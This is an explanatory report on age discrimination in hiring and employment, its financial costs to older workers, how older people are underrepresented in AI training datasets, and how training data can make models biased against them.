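In *Does Ageist Language in Job Ads Predict Age Discrimination in Hiring?*, Burn, Button and colleagues (2022) analysed more than 11,000 advertisements from the 40,000-application experiment. They used machine learning to measure how close each advertisement's phrases were in meaning to common stereotypes of older workers, such as being bad with technology. They then tested whether employers whose phrases were closer to these stereotypes were more likely to call back the younger applicant but not the older one.

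Job-advertisement wording related to stereotypes about health, personality or skills predicted discrimination against older men, but only wording about personality predicted it against older women. This is surprising because the overall evidence of discrimination is weaker for men. Perhaps only some employers discriminate against older men, and their advertisements reflect it, while discrimination against older women is too widespread for wording to predict. The true link between wording and discrimination may also be stronger than estimated, because employers whose advertisements deter most older people have less reason to reject the few who apply.

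In *Help Really Wanted?*, Burn, Firoozi and colleagues (2022) tested how job seekers respond to such wording. They reversed the usual method by posting fictitious advertisements and studying the real people who applied. The advertisements, for administrative, retail sales and security jobs in 14 US cities, attracted 2,646 applicants. The researchers turned everyone down within 24 hours so that nobody would wait for a job that did not exist.

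Each advertisement listed three requirements, and the researchers varied their wording. One neutral requirement for an office assistant was to "enter bills and keep track of invoices". A subtly stereotyped alternative was to "be able to lift 40 pounds". The most openly ageist versions drew on phrases that AARP, an American organisation for older people, had warned about, such as "You must be a fit and energetic person".

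Applicants to the neutral advertisements were 32.7 years old on average, and 20% were over 40. Stereotyped wording of any kind lowered the average age by 2.7 years, and the AARP wording lowered it by 4.6 years. The researchers worked out ages from dates on the résumés and found no sign that applicants hid their age in response to ageist wording.

The share of applicants over 40 fell by 9.4 percentage points when each advertisement had equal weight, but by only 4.4 points when each applicant did.

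Older people may have avoided some of these jobs because of the work itself rather than because they expected bias. Someone with a bad back has good reason to skip a job that involves lifting 40 pounds. This explanation fits the AARP wording less well, because "energetic person" doesn't describe a particular task.

The results for communication skills are harder to explain. Advertisements with stereotyped phrases about communication attracted applicants who were 2.6 years younger on average, even though people in a separate survey rated those phrases as no more ageist than the neutral ones. The age difference may be due to chance, since no single phrase had a significant effect at the 5% level after correction for multiple tests.

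Callback studies cannot measure this kind of deterrence, because their fictitious applicants apply however an advertisement is worded. The effect can also be hidden in an employer's hiring records. Suppose a neutral advertisement attracts 80 younger and 20 older applicants, and the employer hires one in ten from each group, which makes eight younger people and two older people. If ageist wording drives away half of the older applicants and the employer still hires one in ten from each group, it hires eight younger people and one older person. The hiring rates are still equal, although half as many older people were hired, and the records do not include the ten people who never applied.

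Burn, Firoozi and colleagues estimated how large the effect of deterring older people from applying might be, compared with discrimination against those who do apply. They started from a labour market with neither problem, in which people over 40 would make up 20% of those hired. Lower callback rates alone would reduce that share to 15.6%, deterrence alone to 16.3%, and both together to 12.6%.

This calculation probably overstates deterrence because it assumes that every advertisement uses stereotyped wording, whereas the callback gap is an average across real employers, including those that do not discriminate. The calculation also leaves out people who skip one advertisement and find a similar job through another.

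### Dismissal, promotion and training

The evidence about people already in work is weaker than the evidence about hiring, because researchers cannot place fictitious employees in a company and see whom it promotes or dismisses. *Worker-related ageism*, a systematic review, found ageism in performance evaluations as well as in hiring, but only two of the articles it covered used experiments.

Company records are also hard to interpret. If workers over 55 attend fewer courses, managers may have stopped offering them places, or the workers may have stopped asking. Both are plausible, since older workers get lower ratings for advancement and are on average less willing to take training. Promotion records have the same problem, because a worker who expects to be passed over may not apply.

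In the first quarter of 2015, according to Neumark and colleagues, US workers aged 55 to 64 left their employers at a rate of 9.9%, compared with 18.7% for those aged 25 to 34. These figures combine resignations with dismissals, and young people change jobs more often, so the rates do not show whether employers choose older workers when they cut staff.

Employers may be more careful about dismissing older workers than about rejecting older applicants. Neumark, Burn and colleagues (2019) explain in *Do State Laws Protecting Older Workers from Discrimination Reduce Age Discrimination in Hiring?* that a dismissed worker can lose substantial earnings and pension rights, and that lawyers can identify others who lost their jobs at the same time. A rejected applicant usually loses less and has no way of knowing who else the employer turned down.

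### Is the motive prejudice or cost?

Economists distinguish taste-based discrimination, in which employers act on dislike, from statistical discrimination, in which they use age to guess at something that affects profits, such as sick leave. Both are illegal under US law. A correspondence study cannot directly tell them apart, but several results are evidence against particular cost-based explanations.

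One such explanation is that employers expect older workers to retire soon. But Neumark and colleagues report that 36.4% of new employees aged 25 to 34 were out of work within a year, the same share as among those aged 55 to 64. The jobs in their experiment also needed little training, so an employer would lose little if someone left early.

Employers may also doubt older applicants' computer skills. In administrative jobs, listing computer skills helped older applicants by about 3.4 percentage points more than it helped younger ones, which suggests that some employers do. But the gap between older and younger applicants was about 9 points, so these doubts can explain only part of it.

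Older applicants who had risen to better jobs before taking a bridge job did not receive more callbacks than those who had stayed in low-level jobs. This suggests that employers did not see a long career in low-level jobs as a sign that an applicant lacked ability.

Employers could also worry that discrimination lawsuits would make older workers expensive to dismiss. To test this, Neumark, Burn and colleagues sent applications for retail jobs in all 50 US states and compared states with stronger and weaker age discrimination laws. If employers feared lawsuits, older applicants should have done worse in states that allow larger damages. They did no worse, and in the researchers' preferred estimates they did better. This evidence is limited because the laws had changed little for decades, so the researchers couldn't compare the same state before and after a change. The estimates also depended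 on how much weight the researchers gave each state.

Employers' beliefs about older workers seem to contribute to discrimination. Burn, Button and colleagues describe a survey by Carlsson and Eriksson in which employers thought older workers were less able to learn, less flexible and less ambitious. In another study, recruiters rated hypothetical older candidates as less skilled, and these ratings explained more of the discrimination against older women than against older men.

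But such beliefs can be wrong. Ng and Feldman, for example, found no support for the idea that older workers resist change. An employer who rejects a 60-year-old for that reason may sincerely believe the decision is about cost, even though it rests on a stereotype. Better information about the applicant might change that employer's mind, but it would have less effect on someone who simply prefers younger colleagues.

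## What does ageism cost in money?

Losing a job late in a career can easily cost a worker more than $100,000 in pay. Ageism probably causes only part of that loss, and nobody has measured how much. Two national estimates for the United States are widely quoted. AARP's *The Economic Impact of Age Discrimination* puts the lost output at $850 billion for 2018. *Ageism Amplifies Cost and Prevalence of Health Conditions* (Levy et al., 2020) puts the extra health spending at $63 billion a year. Both figures depend on strong assumptions, and they cannot be added together.

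### Losing a job after 50

*How Secure Is Employment at Older Ages?* (Johnson and Gosselin, 2018) used a long-running national survey to follow 2,086 Americans from their early fifties to at least 65. At the start, all of them worked full time and had been self-employed or with the same employer for at least five years. Later, 56% left a job involuntarily for reasons connected with the employer and suffered serious financial harm.

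"Involuntarily" covers more than dismissal here. Half of this group, or 28% of the whole sample, lost their jobs to a layoff or a business closing. Another 13% of the sample quit because they were unhappy at work, for example over pay or a supervisor. A further 13% retired at least two years earlier than they had expected, and some of them may have been glad to. Failing health explains few of these early retirements, since excluding people whose health had recently worsened lowered the 56% by only about one point.

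"Serious harm" meant at least six months without work, or a fall of at least half in weekly earnings that lasted at least two years. Only 10% of the workers who suffered such a loss ever earned as much per week again. This group excludes anyone who was laid off and found a similar job within three months, so the 10% figure describes recovery from the worst job losses, which do more damage than the average one.

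Median household income fell by 42% after these job losses, from $93,710 to $54,810 in 2018 dollars. Household income includes a spouse's pay and any unemployment benefits, so the workers' own earnings probably fell further. About a third of those affected lost a job this way more than once. According to ProPublica's *How We Measured Involuntary Job Losses Among Older Workers*, the results were similar for people without full-time jobs or long service.

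### Finding another job

Older people who lose long-held jobs are less likely than younger people to be working again a few years later. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) covers people who, between 2023 and 2025, lost a job they had held for at least three years because their employer closed, moved, ran short of work or abolished the position. By January 2026, 72.9% of those aged 25 to 54 had a job again, compared with 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64 and 38.6% of those aged 65 and over.

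Most of this gap comes from people who stop looking for work. The previous survey, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Long-tenured displaced workers by age, sex, race, Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, found that about 16% of both those aged 25 to 54 and those aged 55 to 64 were still unemployed in January 2024. But 28.6% of the older group were neither working nor looking for work, compared with 8.8% of the younger group. Some had chosen to retire, and others may have given up after months of rejections.

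Among people who keep looking for work, the age gap in long-term unemployment is now fairly small. The figures below show the share of unemployed people who had been looking for at least 27 weeks, the usual US definition of long-term unemployment. They come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployed people by age, sex, race, Hispanic or Latino ethnicity, marital status* (2026) and the matching table for 2025.

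| Age | 2025 average | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 23% | 28% |
| 45–54 | 29% | 34% |
| 55–64 | 25% | 31% |
| 65 and over | 28% | 34% |

In 2025, unemployed people aged 55 to 64 had been looking for work for 26.7 weeks on average, about 1.2 times as long as those aged 25 to 34. In 2014 the ratio was about 1.5. The fall may not mean that employers have become fairer, because people who give up looking no longer count as unemployed. In 2018, for example, the unemployment rate was 2.9% for Americans aged 55 to 59 and 3.3% for those aged 25 to 54, but 28% of the older group were outside the labour force, compared with 18% of the younger group (Truesdale, 2021).

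### Lower pay and a smaller pension

Many people who lose a long-held job and find work again earn less than before. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 49% of displaced workers who had moved from one full-time job to another were earning at least as much as before in January 2026, down from 62% two years earlier. These figures cover all ages, so such pay cuts are common among younger workers too.

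Johnson and Gosselin note that people who lose their jobs shortly before retirement often have to draw on their savings sooner than planned. If investments grow by 4% a year after inflation, someone who withdraws $20,000 at 58 will have about $28,500 less at 67.

Some also claim their Social Security pension early, which permanently lowers the monthly payment. Under current rules, a person born in 1960 or later who claims at 62 instead of 67 gets 30% less each month. If the full pension is $2,000 a month, claiming at 62 reduces it to $1,400, but the person collects $84,000 before turning 67. Ignoring interest, someone who waits until 67 catches up to the same total at the age of 78 years and 8 months, and is ahead after that. People who live a long time therefore lose the most by claiming early, and they may be least able to go back to work when the money runs short.

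By age 65, median household income was 14% lower for people who had gone through one of the damaging job separations than for those who had not ($61,910 against $72,000). The two groups' incomes had differed by only 1% when they were in their early fifties. The comparison group included people who left work because of illness, so the gap with people whose careers were unbroken is probably larger than 14%.

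### A worked example

A hypothetical worker who earns $60,000 a year and plans to retire at 67 loses the job at 58. Nine months out of work cost the worker $45,000. The next job pays 20% less, or $12,000 a year, for the remaining eight and a quarter years, which costs another $99,000. The total is $144,000 in lost wages. If employers pay 5% of salary into a pension, the lost contributions add $7,200, plus whatever that money would have earned.

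Nine months is a reasonable assumption for a man. In October 2026, unemployed men aged 55 to 64 had been looking for 40.6 weeks on average and women for 27.1 weeks. Both are figures for a single month, and they measure searches that had not yet ended. The 20% pay cut is only an illustration. The total depends heavily on both assumptions:

| After the job loss | Pay lost by 67 |
|---|---|
| Nine months out, then the old salary | $45,000 |
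| Six months out, then 20% less | $132,000 |
| Nine months out, then 20% less | $144,000 |
| Nine months out, then 50% less | $292,500 |
| No further work | $540,000 |

These figures exclude inflation, pay rises and unemployment benefits. Many displaced workers over 55 leave the labour force, so the last row is not an extreme case. However, those who wanted to retire would not count all of the $540,000 as a loss.

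### Women and low-paid workers

In Johnson and Gosselin's study, 57% of women and 56% of men had a damaging separation. Household income fell slightly less for women, by 38% compared with 42% for men, because husbands usually earned more than their wives and so the household kept the larger salary. This measure can hide how much of her own income a woman lost. Among people who had gone through a separation, median household income at 65 was $52,680 for women and $68,780 for men.

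The evidence on whether older women take longer to find work is inconsistent. AARP says they do, citing averages of 31.4 weeks for women over 50 and 28.6 for men, but those figures are from a single month, October 2019. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics averages for 2025, unemployed women aged 55 to 64 had been looking for 25.0 weeks and men for 28.1. Figures from the displaced worker survey also vary widely. The share of displaced men aged 55 to 64 who had left the labour force fell from 36.6% in January 2024 to 19.6% in January 2026.

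Low-paid workers lose fewer dollars but have less money to fall back on. In Johnson and Gosselin's sample, household income fell by 46% for people who had not finished high school, from $52,990 to $28,700, and by 42% for college graduates, from $140,440 to $80,850. The less educated group was somewhat more likely to earn its old weekly pay again (14% against 8%), perhaps because a low wage is easier to match.

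By 65, the pattern had changed. College graduates who had gone through a job separation had household incomes 25% below those of other graduates, though they had started out 8% behind. Among people without a high school diploma, those who had gone through a separation had slightly higher incomes than those who had not. About a fifth of this less-educated group left work because of poor health or family duties, and many of them were in the comparison group, so the difference does not mean that job loss helped.

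People with lower household incomes are also more likely to feel unable to change jobs or return to work because of age discrimination. In a survey for AARP, half of the respondents with household incomes under $50,000 said they had felt this way, compared with 36% of those with incomes over $85,000.

### How much of the loss is due to discrimination?

Much of the loss would happen without any age discrimination, because losing a long-held job hurts workers of all ages. In January 2026, 42.7% of the displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were not working, compared with 27.1% of those aged 25 to 54. The 15.6-point difference is a little over a third of the older group's figure, and it includes people who were happy to retire.

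In the AARP survey, only 9.9% of men and 7.5% of women who had retired in the previous five years gave age discrimination as a reason. But Johnson and Gosselin found that 55% of people who had newly retired in 2014 said they had been forced or partly forced to retire. Ill health and layoffs probably account for much of the difference. Self-reports could also understate or overstate discrimination, since employers rarely say that age was the reason, and people may suspect it when it wasn't.

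The hiring experiments offer another way to estimate how much of the $144,000 is due to discrimination. In the largest US experiment, the callback gap was 18% at about age 50 and 35% at about 65. If these gaps lengthen a job search in proportion, the worker in the example would have found a job in 5.9 to 7.4 months without them, instead of nine. Starting the $48,000 job that much sooner would have been worth about $6,500 to $12,600, less than a tenth of the total.

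That is a low estimate, because it assumes that discrimination had nothing to do with the job loss or the pay cut. Someone who gets fewer offers may have to accept a lower-paying one. If discrimination caused the entire pay cut as well as the longer search, it would account for about $107,000 to $115,000. If the employer dismissed this worker because of age, discrimination would account for the full $144,000.

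A pay cut can also have causes other than discrimination. After 20 years with one company, a worker may earn a premium for seniority and for knowledge of that company's systems, which a new employer has no reason to pay for. Existing studies do not separate these causes from discrimination.

### The $850 billion estimate

AARP commissioned its estimate from the Economist Intelligence Unit. The researchers asked how much larger the US economy would have been in 2018 if people aged 50 and over had faced no age discrimination at work. They considered people who retired against their will, people stuck in part-time or badly paid jobs, and people who were unemployed or had given up looking for work. For each group, they estimated how many people were affected by discrimination and how much more those people would otherwise have worked or earned. They then used these results in a model of the US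 economy to calculate the effects on jobs, wages and output.

The result was a 4.1% increase in output. Involuntary retirement accounted for 57% of that increase, so the total depends heavily on how many retirements the researchers attributed to discrimination. They based that number partly on their own survey of 5,000 people and partly on the unexpected retirements in Johnson and Gosselin's study. But Johnson and Gosselin did not establish why people retired early, so their figures do not measure discrimination.

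The unemployment estimate has a similar weakness. It is based on what would happen if people over 50 found work as quickly as people under 50. This treats the whole difference as discrimination, even though older job seekers may also be choosier about jobs.

The model also assumes that employers would have work for everyone who wanted it, and it doesn't account for older workers taking jobs that younger people would have had. AARP says researchers have not reached a consensus on this kind of crowding out. The estimate depends heavily on this assumption. In the scenario, the share of men over 50 in the labour force rises from 52.8% to 55.1%, and the share of women from 41.1% to 44.7%. With 117.4 million Americans over 50, that is roughly 3.5 million extra people, yet the model produces 8.6 million extra jobs. The other jobs presumably come from knock-on effects, such as shops hiring staff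 because older workers have more money to spend.

AARP attributes a disproportionate share of the cost to women, and a third of the total to women's involuntary retirement alone. This is hard to reconcile with its own survey, in which fewer women than men said that discrimination had led them to retire.

Some modeling choices lower the estimate, such as not fully counting the cost of denying older workers training. Overall, though, $850 billion is better read as the result of an optimistic scenario than as a measured loss.

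### The $63 billion estimate

Levy and colleagues estimated that ageism was responsible for 15.4% of US spending, or about one dollar in seven, on eight expensive kinds of health condition, including heart disease, among people aged 60 and over. They also attributed 17 million cases of illness in one year to ageism. They considered three forms of it: discrimination against older people, negative age stereotypes, and older people's negative views of their own ageing. For their estimates, they combined the link between each form and illness with national data on health spending, and removed the overlap between the three.

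The main assumption is that ageism causes the extra illness, as Levy's stereotype embodiment theory proposes. As a simplified example, suppose half of older people have negative views of ageing and are 40% more likely to develop a certain disease. If the views cause all of the extra risk, they account for about 17% of cases (0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 1.2). If poverty or earlier illness explains half of the extra risk, the share falls to about 9%. Levy and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but this does not rule out the possibility that illness causes negative views of ageing.

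The two estimates should not be added to get a total yearly cost of ageism in the United States, because they cover different age groups and treat health spending in opposite ways. Levy and colleagues count health spending as a cost of ageism. AARP measures economic output, which includes health spending, so more of it counts as a gain. AARP projects that ending age discrimination would raise health care spending by $674 billion in 2050, because people would have more money to spend on it.

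## How well are older people represented in the data AI learns from?

Older people make up a small share of most of the image and speech datasets that researchers have checked, and many datasets don't record age. Outsiders know much less about the text and user data behind commercial AI systems, because companies rarely publish the ages of the people it comes from.

A dataset can represent older people poorly in three ways. It may include few or none of them, which leaves a model little to learn from. It may include them without labelling their age, so nobody can count them or test a model on them separately. Or it may show them only in narrow roles, such as patients. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. For example, adding 10,000 recordings from a memory clinic would greatly increase the number of older voices but add very little ordinary conversation.

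### The 2021 review of face datasets

*Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets* (Park, Bernstein and colleagues, 2021) examined the documentation of 92 face datasets from face recognition papers published between 2014 and 2019. Only 24 recorded anything about age. Five gave an age range that extended past 65, and only one, the Iranian Face Database, reached 85. Even there, only 7.5% of the 616 people were in the age categories above 60, and the median category was 21 to 30. For comparison, 13% of Americans were 65 or over in 2010.

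Among the datasets that gave an age range, the oldest person in each was 56 on average. This is partly because students are convenient to recruit. A quarter of the datasets with age information drew on university students, and one consisted of 100 students at Korea University aged 20 to 30.

The figure of five in 92 probably understates how many datasets include older faces, because 68 of the other 87 recorded nothing about age. The review is strong evidence that dataset creators rarely documented age, but its evidence that older people were missing comes from a much smaller group of datasets.

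Researchers also still use old datasets as the population ages. MORPH, a face dataset from 2006, was a standard benchmark in *From Age Estimation to Age-Invariant Face Recognition* (2025). Its subjects are 16 to 77 years old, with an average age of 33.

### How datasets record age

In 58% of the datasets with age information, the creators recorded ages while photographing people in person. This is the most reliable method, but those datasets averaged only about 315 people. In another 21%, the creators worked out ages from other records, such as an actor's date of birth and a film's release date. Those datasets averaged about 169,000 people, and the ages are usually accurate to within a few years.

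In 13% of the datasets, students or online workers guessed people's ages from their faces. Such guesses can be wrong in a consistent direction. Park and colleagues cite a study in which online workers were more likely to label men's faces "young" and women's faces "old".

Software now does much of the guessing about people's ages. AffectNet, one of the largest public collections of facial expressions, has no age labels, so *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025) added them with a program whose average error is about five years. An error of that size can move a 67-year-old out of the group aged 65 and over.

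Errors in age labels matter more when the group is small. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people in a dataset are over 65. A program correctly identifies 40 of them, but also puts 2% of the 950 younger people, or 19, in the oldest group. It labels 59 people as older, which is close to the true number, but about a third of them are younger. Testing a model on older people with these labels would give a misleading result.

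Broad age brackets can also hide whether a dataset includes older people. One dataset in the 2021 review put everyone "31 and above" in a single group, so its labels would be the same whether the oldest person was 35 or 95. Others used only words, such as "young" and "old", without defining them.

Some widely used face datasets still group older people into one wide age bracket. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (2026) lists the brackets in Adience, one of which covers ages 38 to 43 while the oldest covers 60 to 100. FairFace puts everyone aged 70 or over in one bracket, but UTKFace gives an exact age for every face, from 0 to 116. A bracket that starts at 60 may consist almost entirely of people in their sixties. The same problem led North and Fiske to separate the "young-old" from the "old-old".

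Park and colleagues recommend recording exact ages where possible, and using census age brackets where exact ages would threaten people's privacy.

### Newer image datasets

Developers train image generators on LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned images from the web. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) sampled about a million of its links and found 79,902 faces large enough to analyse. Two programs estimated the people's ages, and both sets of estimates were heavily concentrated between 20 and 39.

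The programs also found fewer middle-aged and older women than expected from the overall shares of women and of each age group. Men made up 57% to 61% of the faces according to one program and more than 70% according to the other. However, one of the programs picks the correct age group only 60% of the time. If both tend to underestimate women's ages, that could explain part of this shortfall.

Older people can be underrepresented even in datasets meant to balance ages. Sony AI created the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) to test image models for bias, and wanted roughly equal numbers of people in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry. With five age groups, about 20% of the people should have been 60 or over. According to the counts in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025), only 4.4% were, while 55% were aged 18 to 29.

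Hutiri and Hoag (*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, 2025) attribute the age imbalance to crowdsourcing, in which outside companies recruited people to submit their own photographs. Participants also had to pass an English test and use a digital camera or phone released in 2011 or later. These requirements may have excluded some older people, though Sony did not test this.

Sony's researchers ran the same kinds of tests on other image datasets. The table shows the oldest group's share of the age-labelled images in those tests. Some of the tests used only part of a dataset.

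| Dataset | Label of the oldest group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FACET | "Older" | 6.8% |
| FHIBE | 60 and over | 4.4% |
| WIDER FACE | "Senior" | 4.1% |
| MIAP | "Older" | 3.8% |

Only FHIBE's label gives an age, so the rows are not strictly comparable. For COCO, another standard image collection, the researchers broke the results down by gender and skin tone but not by age. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), a large audit of a related web collection, also leaves out age and labels only gender and race or ethnicity. It found that 42% of the people its software marked in the images were men and 35% were women.

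Specialised datasets can be far more skewed towards young people. *PairHuman* (2025) describes a dataset of 201,922 portrait subjects for generating pictures of two people together. About 98% of the subjects are between 20 and 39, roughly 60 subjects are in their fifties, and nobody is older. The creators attribute this to their focus on artistic portrait photography, where most subjects are young. In 11K Hands, a set of 11,076 hand photographs, 96% of the 190 participants are in their twenties, according to *Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance* (2026).

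The skew towards youth in photographs of celebrities is much stronger for women than for men. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) audited CelebA, a popular set of celebrity faces, and found that 73% of the women were aged 20 to 29, compared with 36% of the men.

Older people are also underrepresented in test data. For a test of expression recognition, *Bridging the gap in FER* found more than 500 suitable images per expression for adults under 60, but only 114 for older people, and none of an older person looking surprised. *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning* (2025) found a similar shortage across many expression datasets combined. The shortage is not inevitable, since two of these datasets, FACES and Lifespan, cover ages from young adulthood to later life.

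Some published figures on age are unreliable. *AI-Face* (Lin, Santosh and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 1.6 million faces, of which 49.67% are labelled as aged 25 to 44. *Breaking Bias* (Amundsen, 2025), a review of ageism in AI, gives 38% for that age group in the same dataset and 9.3% for people over 65. The 38% figure contradicts the dataset's own paper, so the 9.3% figure is doubtful too. About three-quarters of the faces are computer-generated, so the ages partly reflect what image generators produce.

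A dataset can have a low share of older people and still reflect a country's population. Amundsen reports that people over 65 are typically less than 10% of each country's participants in Casual Conversations v2, a set of videos of 5,567 paid volunteers in seven countries. That share would be too low for the United States, but it could be about right for a system used in India or the Philippines, where less than 10% of the population is over 65.

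### Voices

Speech datasets also tend to skew towards younger speakers. In Mozilla's Common Voice project, volunteers record themselves reading sentences aloud. In its Pashto collection, 37% of speakers are in their twenties, 30% are in their thirties or forties, and 7% are teenagers, according to *Pashto Common Voice* (2026). The remaining 26% includes everyone aged 50 or over and anyone who did not give an age.

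A dataset's name can mislead readers about who is in it. *Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models* (2024) used more than 15,000 recorded sessions to train software that looks for signs of depression. The researchers called this collection "General Population", but nobody in it was over 65 and the average age was 30.

*SeniorTalk* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 speech collections devoted to older voices, in languages including Japanese, Mandarin, French and English. Their definitions of "older" vary, and two of the Mandarin collections start at 55. In seven, people read prepared text aloud. Only one consists of conversation, and it has just three hours of speech. Five of the 12 are not available to other researchers.

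Many of these collections also show older people in narrow roles. One is for detecting early dementia, and another records people with chronic illnesses. Two French collections are for systems that detect distress in the home, and a Japanese one is for robots that work in elder care. These collections contain little of what a 75-year-old might say to a voice assistant when booking a train or arguing about football.

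Chen and colleagues tried to fill part of the gap by recording 101 conversations, totaling 55.5 hours, among 202 people aged 75 to 85 from 16 Chinese provinces. The speech is spontaneous, but the researchers chose topics they considered relevant to older people, such as health, pets and retirement. About two-thirds of the speakers are women.

*WildElder* (2025) covers a wider range of subjects, including science, history and nature as well as family and health. It contains 33.7 hours of Mandarin speech from 619 online videos, mostly of people between 70 and 85. People who post or appear in videos at 80 may be unusually fluent or confident, which would bias this collection too.

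Recordings of older speakers are often in separate datasets. *Exploring Speech Foundation Models for Speaker Diarization Across Lifespan* (2026), which tests software that identifies who is speaking when, used three datasets for adults in general and needed a fourth, SeniorTalk, to cover older adults. A developer who uses only the standard datasets could easily leave out older speakers without noticing.

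### Online text

Web pages rarely give their author's age, so the evidence on how many older people wrote the text that language models learn from is indirect. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had approved. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 Pew Research Center survey in which 64% of Reddit's US users were between 18 and 29.

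Reddit users chose the pages, but other people wrote most of them, including journalists and academics of all ages, so the 64% figure does not measure how much of the text young people wrote. Later models also learn from much broader collections, which can include books by authors who were old when they wrote them or are long dead.

A collection of text could mention older people often and still contain few of their own accounts of their lives. It can also show them in a narrow range of roles. The twentieth-century newspapers in Ng and Chow's study focused on welfare and pensions, and a language model that learns from newspapers like these gets many examples of older people as recipients of help and fewer of them as colleagues or customers.

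### Clinical trials and medical images

Older people have more illnesses than younger people, but they have often been under-represented in the trials that test treatments. *Participation of Patients 65 Years of Age or Older in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Lewis and colleagues, 2003) found that 32% of participants in US cancer trials between 1997 and 2000 were 65 or over, compared with 61% of people newly diagnosed with cancer. One reason is that trials often exclude people with other health problems. The gap may have changed since then and may differ for other diseases.

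This example also shows why using the same target share of older people for every dataset makes little sense. A share of 32% would be ample in a set of face photographs, but a cancer dataset would need about twice that to match the share among cancer patients.

How well medical image collections represent older people depends on where the images come from. Hospitals scan many older people, so their archives may contain plenty of them, but nearly all as patients. People who volunteer for health studies, by contrast, tend to be healthier than average. UK Biobank, a British study that has scanned tens of thousands of its volunteers, recruited people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010. It began with nobody over 70, though its volunteers have grown older since.

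### Paid raters and AI users

The people who rate a language model's answers during training influence which answers it learns to give. OpenAI's *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential use of this method. Nineteen of the contractors who wrote or rated answers completed a demographic survey. Fourteen were under 35, one was between 55 and 64, and none was older. This was a small group at one company, and rating work has since grown into a large industry, so today's raters may be quite different.

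Users also supply training data if a company trains its models on their conversations or ratings. In a 2025 Pew survey, 58% of US adults under 30 said they had used ChatGPT, compared with 10% of those 65 and over. The gap in training data could be larger or smaller, because the survey measured whether people had ever used ChatGPT, not how much they used it.

*Generative AI in aging societies* (Seifert, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop. If older people use AI less, their preferences and ways of speaking may be less visible in the data that developers learn from. If the resulting systems portray older people poorly, fewer older people may want to use AI. Each step is plausible, but Seifert presents the loop as a framework for research and does not measure it.

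Almost all of the figures on images and speech come from public datasets, which academics can download and inspect. Commercial developers also use private data, and Amundsen notes that the real extent of age bias could therefore be greater or smaller than studies of public datasets suggest. A company that asks users for their date of birth at sign-up could publish the age make-up of its conversation data without releasing any conversations.

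## How can training data make a model biased against older people?

A model can become biased against older people because its training data includes too few of them, or because the data records prejudiced decisions about them or prejudiced descriptions of them. Collecting more data often helps when older people are underrepresented, but more data from the same source doesn't remove the prejudice.

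*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses two imaginary engineers to illustrate the difference between having too little data about a group and having biased data. One builds a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She adds photographs of women until there are as many as of men, and the detector improves. Her colleague trains a model to predict job candidates' suitability from ratings people gave earlier candidates, and the model rates women lower. He adds data on many more women, but nothing changes because the new ratings are as biased as the old ones. Adding data about older people would likewise help in the first case but not in the second.

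Training data can make a model biased against older people in at least five ways. Under-representation directly causes only one of them, a shortage of examples. Prejudiced labels, stereotyped text and proxies for age can all bias a model even if half of its training data comes from older people. A model that always picks the most likely output can also leave older people out whenever they are a minority in the data, even if the data matches the population exactly.

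### Too few examples

Training usually minimises the average error over all the examples, so a small group has little influence on the result. The simplest possible model shows why. It outputs one number, m, for everybody. Suppose the correct number is 0 for younger people and 1 for older people, and older people make up a share p of the data. The squared error is (1 − m)² for each older person and m² for each younger person, so the average is:

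p(1 − m)² + (1 − p)m²

The slope of this expression is 2m − 2p, so the average error is smallest when m = p. Older people's error is then (1 − p)², and younger people's is p².

| Older people's share | Fitted value | Older people's error | Younger people's error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| 15% | 0.15 | 0.7225 | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

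Raising older people's share of the training data from 5% to 15% reduces the model's error for them by only a fifth. Balancing the data makes the error equal across age groups, but the model is then wrong about everyone. A developer who looked only at the average error would think the model trained on 5% older people was the best of the three.

Balancing the data does not solve the problem on its own because the model has no input that distinguishes the groups. If it also receives each person's age, it can output 0 for younger people and 1 for older people, and both errors fall to zero even when older people are 5% of the data. The number of older people then matters more than their share. Real people of the same age differ, so a model trained on five older people will estimate the average for older people much less precisely than one trained on 500. A model can therefore perform badly for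 a small group even when its training data matches the population, as Suresh and Guttag point out.

The way a developer measures error also affects how much influence a small group has on the model. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example that uses absolute error instead of squared error. A group with 10% of the data then has almost no influence, and the fitted value is close to the one that suits the majority. The paper proposes a training method that gives extra weight to examples with large errors. The method doesn't require data on age, which many datasets lack. In a one-number model, though, it can only spread the error more evenly.

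Some models work well for a group that makes up little of their training data. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took models already trained on a random sample of a dataset and trained them further on sets of a fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A model that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays was equally accurate on older patients whether or not the further training included any. But a skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the further training left out that source.

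Their explanation is that a model represents some groups more separately than others. A model converts each image into a list of numbers before it gives an answer. If images of older and younger patients with the same diagnosis produce similar numbers, what the model learns from younger patients also works for older ones.

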